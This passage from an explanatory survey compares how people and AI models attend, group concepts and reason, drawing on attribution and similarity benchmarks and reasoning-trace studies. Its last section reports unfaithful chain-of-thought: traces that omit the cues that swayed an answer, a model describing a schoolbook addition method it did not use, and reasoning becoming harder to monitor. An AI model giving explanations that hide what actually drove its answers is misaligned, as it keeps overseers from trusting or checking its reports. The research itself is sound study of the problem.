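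|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cow | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Only the cow's head | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Six squares of meadow and two of legs, with the strongest on the meadow | 8 | 2 | 0.17 | 0 |

The classifier's explanation alignment is 0.50 by IoU and 0.67 by the Pointing Game. The second photograph shows how the two measures differ. The map gets a lower IoU because it leaves out most of the cow, although the head is enough to recognise the animal and is probably what ClickMe players would have chosen.

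The same arithmetic works for text. A *rationale* is the set of words that a person or a model gives as the grounds for a decision, and a common measure of overlap between two rationales is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the human rationale + words in the model's rationale)

For the review "The film is slow but the ending is wonderful", a person might mark "ending" and "wonderful" as the reasons for calling it positive, while an explanation of the model marks "film", "but" and "wonderful". The two selections share one word, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.4, and IoU is 1/4. F1 gives more credit than IoU for partial overlap.

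Such scores can reveal problems that don't show up in a model's accuracy. Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one model on pictures where the colour always matched the digit, with red for 0, orange for 1 and so on, and another on pictures where the colour was random. Both models were at least 98 per cent accurate on pictures where the colours matched. But the highest-scoring pixel lay on the digit in 69.9 per cent of pictures for the model trained with random colours, and in only 4.8 per cent for the model trained with matching colours.

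The result depends heavily on which region counts as the right one. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a classifier to tell whether a person was smiling, and all three were 92 or 93 per cent accurate. The highest-scoring pixel was on the mouth in 84 per cent of pictures for one copy, in 39 per cent for another and in less than 1 per cent for the third, which relied more on the nose. Someone who accepted only the mouth as evidence would reject the third copy. But a smile changes much of the face, and that copy might do better than the first on people whose mouths are covered.

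Scores also depend on the method that produces the attribution map. When Bang and colleagues used gradients, IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 across 195 ImageNet classifiers. For the 150 classifiers that also worked with Grad-CAM, which produces smoother and broader maps, IoU ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. With gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but transformers' gradient maps tend to break up into rectangular patches, so Bang and colleagues advise against comparing the two types directly.

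That advice affects how to interpret the trade-off across 84 networks, because Fel and colleagues used gradients for both transformers and convolutional networks. Some of the apparent decline in alignment may come from using a method that suits newer designs less well. This cannot explain the whole decline, since ConvNeXt is a convolutional network and its alignment was still far below DenseNet121's.

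### The model or its explanation?

All these scores compare people with an explanation of a model, so they reflect the model's strategy only if the explanation is faithful. If it is not, a model can score low even though it relies on the same evidence as people, or high even though it relies on different evidence.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) shows how much can depend on the choice of explanation method. Shen applied six methods to one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as it answered questions about photographs, and compared the resulting maps with records of where people had looked when answering the same questions. He also ran the erasure test of faithfulness on each map, measuring how much confidence the model kept in its answer. A larger drop in confidence meant that the erased parts had mattered more.

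| Source of the map | Rank correlation with people's maps | Confidence kept as the top 30% of the picture is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and attention combined, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 |
| Attention followed through the layers | −0.010 | 0.901 |
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 |
| Gradients and attention combined, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 |
| GLIMPSE, Shen's own method | 0.250 | 0.617 |
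| People's own maps | – | 0.589 |

The model and its answers were the same in every row, but its apparent agreement with people ranged from negative to moderately positive. A researcher who used only the method in the top row would have concluded that the model tends to give less weight to what people look at.

The last row shows that removing what people had looked at reduced the model's confidence more than removing what any of the explanation methods had picked out. This would be surprising if the model used very different evidence from people, and it suggests that even 0.250 understates the overlap. The test is not conclusive, because erasing the object that a question is about would disturb almost any way of answering it. Shen also chose GLIMPSE's settings partly for their agreement with people, so tuning explains some of its lead on that measure.

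Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, studied the same problem across many individual answers. They measured faithfulness with two quantities from ERASER, a benchmark for language models that give rationales:

sufficiency = confidence on the full input − confidence on the highlighted parts alone

comprehensiveness = confidence on the full input − confidence with the highlighted parts removed

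A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, because the model's confidence in its answer barely falls when it is given only the highlighted parts, and high comprehensiveness, because its confidence falls a lot when those parts are removed. If the grass classifier is 90 per cent confident in "cow", 88 per cent confident when given only the meadow and 20 per cent confident when the meadow is removed, a map highlighting the meadow has a sufficiency of 0.02 and a comprehensiveness of 0.70.

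Ying and colleagues examined four million answers to questions about computer-generated scenes, in which the objects relevant to each question were known exactly. When an explanation was faithful, its agreement with those objects strongly predicted a correct answer. Answers were correct about 90 per cent of the time when their explanations were the most faithful and matched the objects best, compared with about 12.5 per cent when the explanations were faithful but matched worst. When an explanation was unfaithful, its agreement with the relevant objects was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

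This supports the objection, but also shows that the score can be informative once the explanation passes a faithfulness test. It is uncertain how far the finding extends, because the question determines which objects are relevant in these scenes, whereas there can be several good ways to recognise a cow in a photograph. When Ying and colleagues tried to predict which models would do well on a different mix of questions, adding measures of agreement and faithfulness did not improve on predictions from ordinary accuracy. Bang and colleagues likewise found that explanation alignment on ImageNet did not predict how well a classifier could learn a new set of categories.

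A faithful explanation of a text model may look wrong because the model uses words that people ignore. Zhou and colleagues tested whether filler words had little effect on their sentiment classifier, and found that these words' attribution scores stayed between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64 per cent of the time. One reason was that the classifier tended to treat ungrammatical sentences as more negative, so removing a small word could change its output. A person asked for a rationale would not mark "the", so an explanation that correctly showed the model's reliance on it would get a lower overlap score.

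A model can rely on different evidence from people and still be right. In one of Shen's examples, the model was asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed. People's maps centred on the player, while the model's map highlighted the orange surface and the lines, and the model correctly answered clay. In another, people looked at the body of a rowing boat, while the model's map highlighted the oars and the splash, which led it to correctly answer which way the boat was going. In other cases the map pointed to the source of a mistake. When asked which sex used a restroom, the model relied on the sinks, gave too little weight to the urinals, and answered both.

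The tennis example also casts doubt on the human maps. A player's body doesn't show whether a court is clay, so the people who answered correctly must have noticed the surface, even if they spent most of their time looking at the player. A record of gaze or clicks can therefore be an unfaithful explanation of a person's answer, just as an attribution map can be of a model's, and a low agreement score may result from a flaw in either map.

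Experiments that change the picture avoid both problems. When Bang and colleagues gave the coloured squares random colours, the accuracy of the model that had learned to use them fell from 99.6 to 46.1 per cent. This shows that the model relied on colour, without the need for an attribution map. But researchers have to suspect the squares before they can test them this way. An attribution map can give them a reason to do so, even when it is too unreliable to show that the model relies on the squares.

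## Do people and models group things in the same way?

Two classifiers might both rely on a buffalo's body, while one encodes it as similar to a cow and the other as similar to a patch of brown earth. Their attribution maps could look the same, so researchers who want to know how a model groups things measure its representational alignment with people.

### Two ways to compare similarities

*Representational similarity analysis* compares two tables of similarities, one from the model and one from people. For the model's table, a researcher passes a set of pictures through the network, records the representation of each at a chosen stage, and calculates how similar every pair of representations is. A common measure is cosine similarity:

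cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. If each list is treated as an arrow, dividing by the lengths of both arrows means that only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

For the other table, people rate how similar pairs of pictures are from 0 to 10, or arrange the pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. The researcher then correlates the two tables, counting each pair once. Ratings and cosines are on different scales, so researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs.

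Suppose a model and a group of people judge pictures of a buffalo, a spider and some grass.

| Pair | Model's similarity | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Buffalo and grass | 0.55 | 4 |
| Buffalo and spider | 0.40 | 6 |
| Spider and grass | 0.30 | 1 |

The top two pairs swap ranks and the third stays the same, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. A real study needs many more pairs, and one standard set of 118 photographs gives 6,903 pairs.

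In the simpler *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. For the model, researchers find the most similar pair and count the remaining picture as its choice. In the example, buffalo and grass are the most similar pair, so the model's choice is the spider. A person would normally put the two animals together and pick the grass. The triplet counts as a miss, even though the rank correlation for the same numbers was positive. A model's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches a person's, and guessing would give one third.

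This task doesn't require people to agree on what "6 out of 10" means, but the score ignores how close the model came to the human answer. Researchers can recover that by turning the three similarities into probabilities:

p(pair) = exp(similarity of the pair) / sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs

The model in the example gives buffalo and grass a probability of 0.38, and buffalo and spider 0.33. It was nearly indifferent between them.

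### Coarse and fine questions

The largest collection of odd-one-out judgments uses THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) reports that the larger version of this collection holds 4.70 million responses from 12,340 people. These cover fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets. The triplets are random, so they usually combine objects from quite different categories, such as buffalo, spider and grass, and test only coarse distinctions.

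Some triplets, such as "cat, dog, candelabra", have an obvious answer, and others, such as "knife, table, candelabra", do not (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022, *Human alignment of neural network representations*). Because people disagree about the second sort, no model can match them every time. The creators of the dataset collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and put the highest possible score, called the noise ceiling, at about 67 per cent. Guessing would score about 33 per cent, so a model that scores 50 per cent is halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

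*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) separates coarse questions from fine ones. Its dataset, Levels, contains odd-one-out judgments from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. The last column gives the range of scores for standard vision models.

| Level | The three pictures | Human ceiling | Models |
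|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Three different categories | 62% | 36–57% |
| Fine | All from one category | 66% | 46–63% |
| Class boundary | Two from one category, one from another | 89% | 70–94% |

A model can exceed these ceilings because the two scores are calculated differently. Each ceiling is one person's agreement with the majority of the four others who saw the same triplet, while a model's score is its agreement with the majority of all five. That majority is steadier than any individual's choices. The instructions also let participants judge by meaning or by appearance, so some of the disagreement among people may come from using different criteria.

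NIGHTS, another dataset of human judgments, measures fine visual similarity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* uses it alongside the fine level of Levels, and cites earlier work that found models to be uniformly close to people in fine perceptual judgments and further away in coarse ones. The Levels results fit this only partly, because several models were well below the human ceiling at the fine level too. This distinction matters for explanations because, in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, only agreement with people on coarse judgments was associated with more readable features.

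The same model can do very well at one level and very badly at another. ViT-L, a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, scored 93.67 per cent on class-boundary triplets but only 34.84 per cent on THINGS, barely better than guessing. Its training explains much of this gap. The network has to tell a thousand categories apart, but training penalises it equally for calling a lizard a fern or a snake, so it doesn't have to place lizards nearer to snakes than to ferns. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that ViT-B, a smaller version of the same network, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their texture, colour or background. The class-boundary triplets used ImageNet pictures and tested much the same distinctions that the network had learned.

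A model can also distinguish broad categories but miss the differences within them. If it encoded every dog identically and every fern identically, it could separate animals from plants perfectly but would have to guess which of three dogs was the odd one out.

### Training data, objective and scale

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) studied what makes a network's similarities more human-like. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost unrelated to the score on THINGS, with a correlation of 0.099. Scores differed substantially between networks of the same design trained with different objectives, but were similar across designs trained with the same objective. The number of parameters made no consistent difference.

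The training objective also mattered for networks that learn from unlabeled pictures. Some learn to encode two altered versions of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. Others learn only to encode the two versions similarly. The first group agreed better with people, although the second was more accurate on ImageNet.

Training data had a large effect on how closely models agreed with people. Models trained on images with text, or on a very large labelled collection, were generally the closest. Models trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than those trained on ImageNet, even though EcoSet was designed partly to produce more human-like vision. Agreement also depended on the concept. Networks represented food and animals well, but objects to do with sport or royalty poorly.

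The advantage of the larger datasets was clearest after a *linear transformation*, which multiplies every representation by the same table of numbers and leaves the network itself unchanged. The researchers chose the numbers so that the results matched human judgments on some objects, then tested them on others. All the image-and-text models ended up between 60 and 61.5 per cent, though their training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. The researchers therefore doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap.

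Their later paper reports both kinds of score for a newer group of models, with a ceiling of 66.67 per cent.

| Model | What it learned from | Score on THINGS | After a linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 34.84% | 44.40% |
| ViT-S, a small version | ImageNet labels | 39.28% | 50.01% |
| CapPa | Captioning images | 40.58% | 61.04% |
| SigLIP | Matching images with text | 43.20% | 61.53% |
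| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 51.24% | 60.51% |

Among the networks trained on labels, the small one agreed with people better than the large one. SigLIP covers about 30 per cent of the distance from guessing to the ceiling before the transformation and about 85 per cent after it. Much of what people use to group objects is evidently present in SigLIP's representations, but other information outweighs it. ViT-L improves far less, so either it encodes less of what people use or it encodes it in a form that a linear transformation cannot extract.

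The second column is harder to interpret than the first because its models were fitted to human answers. Avitan and Golan found that fitting models to THINGS judgments this way can make the wrong model predict the answers best. A high score after fitting shows that human-like groupings can be extracted from a model, but it doesn't show that the model itself groups things that way.

Few studies have yet tested multimodal models, which handle text and images together. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Levels. They performed about as well as the better standard vision models, or slightly better, but clearly worse than vision models that the team had fine-tuned on human-like similarity judgments. So adding language did not close the gap, at least in those two models, which are now old.

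The paper also tested whether models are uncertain about the same triplets as people, using people's response times as a sign of their uncertainty. For standard models, the correlation between model and human uncertainty was at most 0.19 on coarse and fine triplets, and between 0.21 and 0.43 on triplets at class boundaries. People who expect a model to struggle with the cases they find hard will often be wrong.

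### When is a concept shared?

Similarity scores compare whole representations, while an explanation usually names one part, such as "red" or "furry". Marconato and colleagues require that part to represent what the reader takes the name to mean, and they describe a thought experiment showing how someone could check this. A person has a set of knobs, each of which changes one human concept in a picture, and a display of the numbers inside the model. The person turns the redness knob and looks for the number that changes. If they can find it, they can safely call it "redness".

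For this to work, each of the model's numbers that needs a name must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gπ(ⱼ), Nⱼ)

Mⱼ is the number inside the model, Gπ(ⱼ) is the one human concept that matches it, Nⱼ is random noise, and μⱼ is the rule that connects them. The paper sets two conditions:

1. While the matching concept stays fixed, changing any other concept leaves Mⱼ unchanged.
2. As the matching concept increases, Mⱼ on average always rises or always falls.

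Suppose an apple gets redder in three steps, and a number in the model goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.9. The number meets both conditions if the apple's size doesn't affect it. If it also rises when the apple gets bigger, it breaks the first condition, because a high value could mean a red apple or a large one. A number that goes from 0.1 to 0.9 to 0.4 breaks the second condition, and anyone who assumed that higher meant redder would wrongly pick the second step as the reddest.

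A model can match human similarity judgements perfectly and still fail this test. Rotating all of a model's representations together leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, but a number that encoded only redness may then encode a mixture of redness and size. An explanation method could still try to recover the information about redness, but it would need labelled examples. Marconato and colleagues calculate that, for a vocabulary of yes-or-no concepts, the number of examples could double with each added concept when the model's representation is not aligned with the person's. When it is aligned, the number grows only in proportion to the vocabulary. Ten concepts could therefore require as many as 1,024 examples without alignment, but on the order of ten with it.

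Training a model on human labels for each concept does not guarantee a match either. In one of the paper's examples, a network learns to report the shape and size of a white figure that is always in the centre of the picture. When the figure later appears elsewhere, a second model can partly predict its position from the numbers that supposedly encode only shape and size. Researchers call this *concept leakage*. A reader who assumed the numbers encoded only shape and size would not suspect that position could affect the result.

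Perfect alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. People often communicate successfully without fully agreeing on what their words mean, so the paper suggests measuring the mismatch between people and models and deciding how much of it each application can tolerate.

An explanation also has to use the concepts of its particular reader. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and meaningless to the patient. THINGS pools the judgments of thousands of people, so a model that matches them may still group things differently from the specialist who has to use it.

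### Comparing confusions with a human hierarchy

Human concepts also form hierarchies, in which a buffalo is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. Boggust and colleagues, who also devised Shared Interest, developed *abstraction alignment*, a method that compares a model's confusions with such a hierarchy.

Suppose two classifiers are given the same photograph of a buffalo. The first gives "buffalo" a probability of 0.5, "cow" 0.3 and "sheep" 0.2. The second gives "buffalo" 0.5, "hay" 0.3 and "grass" 0.2. They are equally uncertain if we ignore how the labels are related. But the probabilities of the animals add up to 1.0 for the first classifier and 0.5 for the second. The first is uncertain only about which animal it is, which a person would find easy to understand. The second confuses an animal with hay and grass, which people consider very different things.

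This comparison is finer than error consistency, which counts any two wrong answers as agreement. But it depends on the chosen hierarchy. A zoologist would put buffalo with cows, while a safari guide might put them with lions as dangerous animals. The comparison also uses only the model's outputs. A classifier that relied on grass might confuse buffalo with cows and sheep simply because photographers find all three in fields.

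### What a high score leaves open

Measures of alignment disagree enough that the choice of measure can change the conclusion. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared how people and models learn from images, then checked whether models that resembled people in those learning tasks also resembled them by other measures.

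| Other measure | Correlation with alignment on the learning tasks |
|---|---|
| THINGS, no fitting | 0.54 |
| THINGS, after a linear transformation | 0.61 |
| A separate set of similarity judgments | 0.35 |
| A fine-grained choice task | None found |
| ClickMe maps | −0.48 |

The correlations with THINGS are the highest partly because the learning tasks used the same pictures and their correct answers came from the odd-one-out judgments. The negative correlation with ClickMe is more surprising, because it means that models that learned more like people tended to agree with them less about which pixels mattered. The paper suggests that the two kinds of alignment may conflict, though a common cause, such as the type of training, could also raise one and lower the other. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS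 as its measure of "human-machine alignment". A measure based on ClickMe maps could rank the same models very differently.

Even a genuine match between a model's similarities and people's can have the wrong cause. THINGS represents each object by a single photograph. If the buffalo and the cow both stand in fields, a model could group them by their backgrounds while people group them as animals, and both would choose the same third picture as the odd one out. Photographing the buffalo in a car park would help show whether the model relies on the background. People would still pair the buffalo with the cow, but a model that went by the background might pair it with a van.

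A model can also group things as people do without using those groupings to make decisions. For example, a network might encode each picture as a thousand numbers that together place cows near buffalo and far from ferns. Its final step might use only the number that tracks grass. The network would score well on every similarity test here, because those tests use all the numbers, but it would fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

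## Do language models work through problems as people do?

Unlike image classifiers, many language models write out their working before they answer. Researchers can compare this working with a person's reasoning, but the model produces it in the same way as the answer, and it may not describe the computation that led there. Researchers have therefore also compared people and language models by which problems they get right, how much effort they spend on each and which options they choose.

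### Familiar content and logical errors

People reason more accurately about familiar situations than about abstract ones. In the *Wason selection task*, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The person must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule, but people choose the 3 far more often than the 7. When the cards instead stand for customers, marked "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same.

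Psychologists call this a *content effect*. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) tested five language models for it in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. They wrote new puzzles that could not have been in the models' training data, and gave the same puzzles to people. On very simple inferences, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models both did well whatever the content. On syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises, people and all five models were more accurate when the logically correct answer agreed with common beliefs. Their main error was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. People and models also did better on the Wason task when the rules were realistic, though the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the models.

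The similarities extended to individual problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), reports that models tended to be less confident about the simple inferences and syllogisms that took people longer. This held even after the researchers controlled for content type and whether the answers were correct.

People's and models' errors on the Wason task were less alike. Both had to choose exactly two cards, and people tended to pick the two that the rule mentions, D and 3. Models made this mistake less often, but were more likely than people to choose a card like F, which cannot break the rule. They also gave more correct answers than people. The models' errors depended somewhat on how the researchers scored their answers, so this difference in errors is less certain than the content effects.

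Lampinen and colleagues suggest two possible sources for the resemblance. Models may copy faulty inferences from the human writing they are trained on. Alternatively, because most of their training text is believable, relying on believability may help them predict text, just as it helps people in everyday situations. Neither explanation requires a model to follow the same steps as a person.

These models are now several generations old, and similarities to human reasoning can disappear. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) found that human-like errors appeared as OpenAI's models grew more complex, then vanished in ChatGPT. Someone who had learned to predict the earlier models by imagining a hasty person would have needed a different method for ChatGPT.

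### Response time and the length of reasoning

Researchers can compare reasoning models with people on effort as well as accuracy. These models write out their working before they answer, and the length of this *reasoning trace*, counted in tokens (words and pieces of words), is a measure of their effort. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared trace lengths with people's response times on seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic problems took people the least time and models the fewest tokens. ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another and applies the same change to a new grid, took the most of both.

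*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that the correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces and people's response times averaged 0.57 among problems of the same kind and reached 0.97 between kinds. The higher figure comes from only seven averages, and almost any solver would find arithmetic easier than ARC puzzles. The lower figure is more informative because it reflects differences in difficulty between similar problems, such as two syllogisms or two sums.

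Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that if models needed longer traces to solve harder problems, shortening the traces should make the models fail. They varied the length of the traces that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote for six of the tasks, and in some runs removed the trace. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote traces of about the same length for one-digit and two-digit addition, although people took longer on two-digit addition. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the training data paired harder problems with longer worked solutions, and that models reproduce this pattern whether or not they need the extra steps.

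The comparison of one-digit and two-digit sums used only 12 problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* used 168 arithmetic problems and two models, and compared easier and harder versions in four ways, such as sums with and without carrying. The harder version produced the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the numbers were written as digits but not when they were written as words, and the larger model showed the same asymmetry. A general tendency to write more does not easily explain this. But the count of 47 treats tiny and large differences alike, and several of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

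The same paper's main argument is that the match with people holds even when a model reasons more or less. This argument is weaker than it first appears. The setting meant to change the amount of reasoning barely changed the length of the arithmetic traces, so there was little reason for the match to change.

The paper describes a more informative experiment, in which researchers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's traces. The smaller models still wrote long traces, but the average correlation with human response times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. If copying long demonstrations were enough to produce the match, as Vankov and colleagues suggest, the correlation should have fallen less.

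In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to rule out another shortcut. A model might learn that syllogisms containing "some" and "not" are hard, and write more whenever it is given one. Arthur used 160 problems whose form doesn't indicate how hard they are. Each presents the beginning and end of a short story and two events that might connect them. One story begins with Alec working at a renaissance fair and ends with people having to make something seem like part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

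The study compared seven reasoning models with 120 people, who each saw 40 problems. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur corrected for length. The remaining correlations between trace length and response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so response times accounted for about 5 to 30 per cent of the variation in trace length. An ordinary language model told to think step by step had a correlation of 0.20. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on the same base, had a correlation of 0.33, but the study was too small to show that this difference was real. Some of the weakness in the correlations comes from noise, since averaging GPT-OSS-20B's trace lengths over 25 runs raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55.

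Models and people also tended to fail on the same problems, the kind of overlap that error consistency measures. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on problems that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, and 47.8 per cent of the time on those it got wrong. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models were reasoning rather than recalling memorised answers. The errors could also overlap because some of the official answers are doubtful. People were choosing between two everyday explanations, and they did worse than chance on the problems DeepSeek-R1 got wrong.

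Evidence that language models work through problems as people do is mixed. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested reasoning models on 50 items made from invented words. One model, o4-mini, wrote longer reasoning traces for the items that took people longer, but the overall results did not support a general correspondence between models and people. By contrast, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found parallels in how they decided content moderation dilemmas, a task with no formal logic.

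De Varda and colleagues have since defended the match as being at the "rational" level rather than the "algorithmic" one. They mean that problems make similar demands on people and models, though the two may solve them by different steps. The two people who multiplied 17 by 6 in different ways would both take longer to multiply 347 by 68. A long trace may therefore be a sign that a problem is difficult for the model, but it doesn't show how the model solves it.

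### Predicting what people choose

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on human choices. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. Given an experiment's instructions and a participant's choices so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

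The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and calculated the average negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of choices, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower values are better. Converting each average back into a probability makes the differences easier to judge.

| Model | Average NLL | Equivalent probability |
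|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama before the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did well when the researchers replaced the spaceships in a task's story with magic carpets. It predicted answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although Centaur's training included no studies of logical reasoning.

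A model can predict a person's next choice without doing the task. If someone has pressed the left button six times, "left" is a good guess whatever the buttons do. Generating a whole series of choices is harder, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices rather than a person's. Binz and colleagues had Centaur do this on the horizon task, in which players choose repeatedly between two slot machines, and reported that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree.

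*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reached a different conclusion about the same task. People try the less promising machine more often when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. The choices Centaur generated did not show this effect. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where the sorting rule changes without warning, Centaur made many more errors than people did, often because it kept using the old rule.

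Centaur learned to predict human responses in many experiments without acquiring the limit on short-term memory that shapes some of those responses. Vankov and colleagues cite a memory test in which it repeated 256 digits perfectly, while people usually manage about seven.

Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises similar doubts about inferring shared mechanisms from matching behaviour. The digit test supports these doubts. Centaur could still be useful in psychology, for example by showing how much of people's behaviour a simpler theory fails to predict. It is less useful for interpretability, because it is itself a network with 70 billion parameters, and its predictions do not explain how it makes them.

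### Comparing the steps in written reasoning

Researchers can compare the steps themselves by asking people to think aloud and applying one coding scheme to both their words and models' traces. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) uses a scheme of 28 elements in four groups: properties of valid reasoning, such as coherence; control over one's own reasoning, such as evaluating progress; ways of organising information, such as a hierarchy; and operations, such as breaking a problem into parts. Researchers code the passages where each element occurs, so they can also see how the elements follow or contain one another.

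People monitored their own reasoning and nested one line of thought inside another more often than models did. Models tended to move straight from one step to the next, especially on problems without a clearly defined goal. The elements of reasoning also predicted correct answers better for people than for models. A person who writes "let me check that" has usually checked something, but the same words in a model's trace may be less connected to whether the answer is right.

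The comparison includes only 54 recordings of people, and thinking aloud may change how they reason. De Varda told MIT News, in *The cost of thinking* (2025), that the models' traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is correct, and he concluded that the actual computation probably doesn't happen in language. If so, a coding scheme compares what people say with what models write, and the underlying processes could be more or less alike than these accounts.

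### How a model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) looks past the account to the computation. The researchers traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers simple questions. They looked for features, parts of the model's internal activity that respond to recognisable properties such as "a number ending in 6", and for the influence of these features on one another. When the model adds 36 and 59 without written working, two routes operate in parallel:

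1. One route estimates the size of the sum. It combines something near 36 with something near 60 and arrives at roughly 92.
2. The other route works only on the last digits. Features that act like entries in an addition table connect a 6 and a 9 to an answer ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5, so neither route has to produce the whole answer.

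When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. These steps are valid and give 95, but the researchers had traced a different process. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, in the terms introduced earlier.

The model's explanation of addition doesn't match its method because it learned the two separately. Training adjusted the model until it produced correct sums, without requiring any particular internal method. The model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they add, much like the explanation-writing systems that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

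The researchers traced the computation in this example through a simplified substitute for the model, which may have missed part of the process. The example also covers only an explanation written after the answer. If a reasoning model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before answering, later steps can use those words, so the written method may be part of how the model reaches its answer.

### How often models mention what influenced them

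Researchers usually test whether a model's written trace is faithful by adding a cue to the question and checking whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a model chooses option B on a multiple-choice question, but switches to C when the question includes a remark that a professor favours C. The remark changed the answer, so a faithful trace should mention it.

Chua and Evans (2025) used a test of this kind with questions on academic subjects in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* The reasoning models described the cue's influence much more often than all the other models in the study. DeepSeek-R1 did so 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with reward models, which score a model's responses, makes the traces less faithful.

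How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful hints less than 2 per cent. Helpful hints are harder to interpret, because the model might have found the right answer anyway. Even so, no single percentage can describe how faithful a model's traces are. Where researchers look also matters, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases in which a model's working and its final answer diverge.

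Planted cues are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful traces in response to ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, and argues for it differently each time. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", citing the rivers' lengths in one case and their sources in the other. Reasoning models again did better than others, but were not entirely faithful.

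A third approach is to alter the trace. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which models still reached the correct answer after researchers cut a trace short or inserted errors. This suggests that the models did not rely entirely on the text. The paper also notes an objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside. A trace that describes the wrong process could therefore pass if the model's outputs were consistent. Claude's account of carrying might have passed for this reason.

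These results may not apply to the latest systems, and more capable models do not necessarily produce more faithful reasoning traces. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

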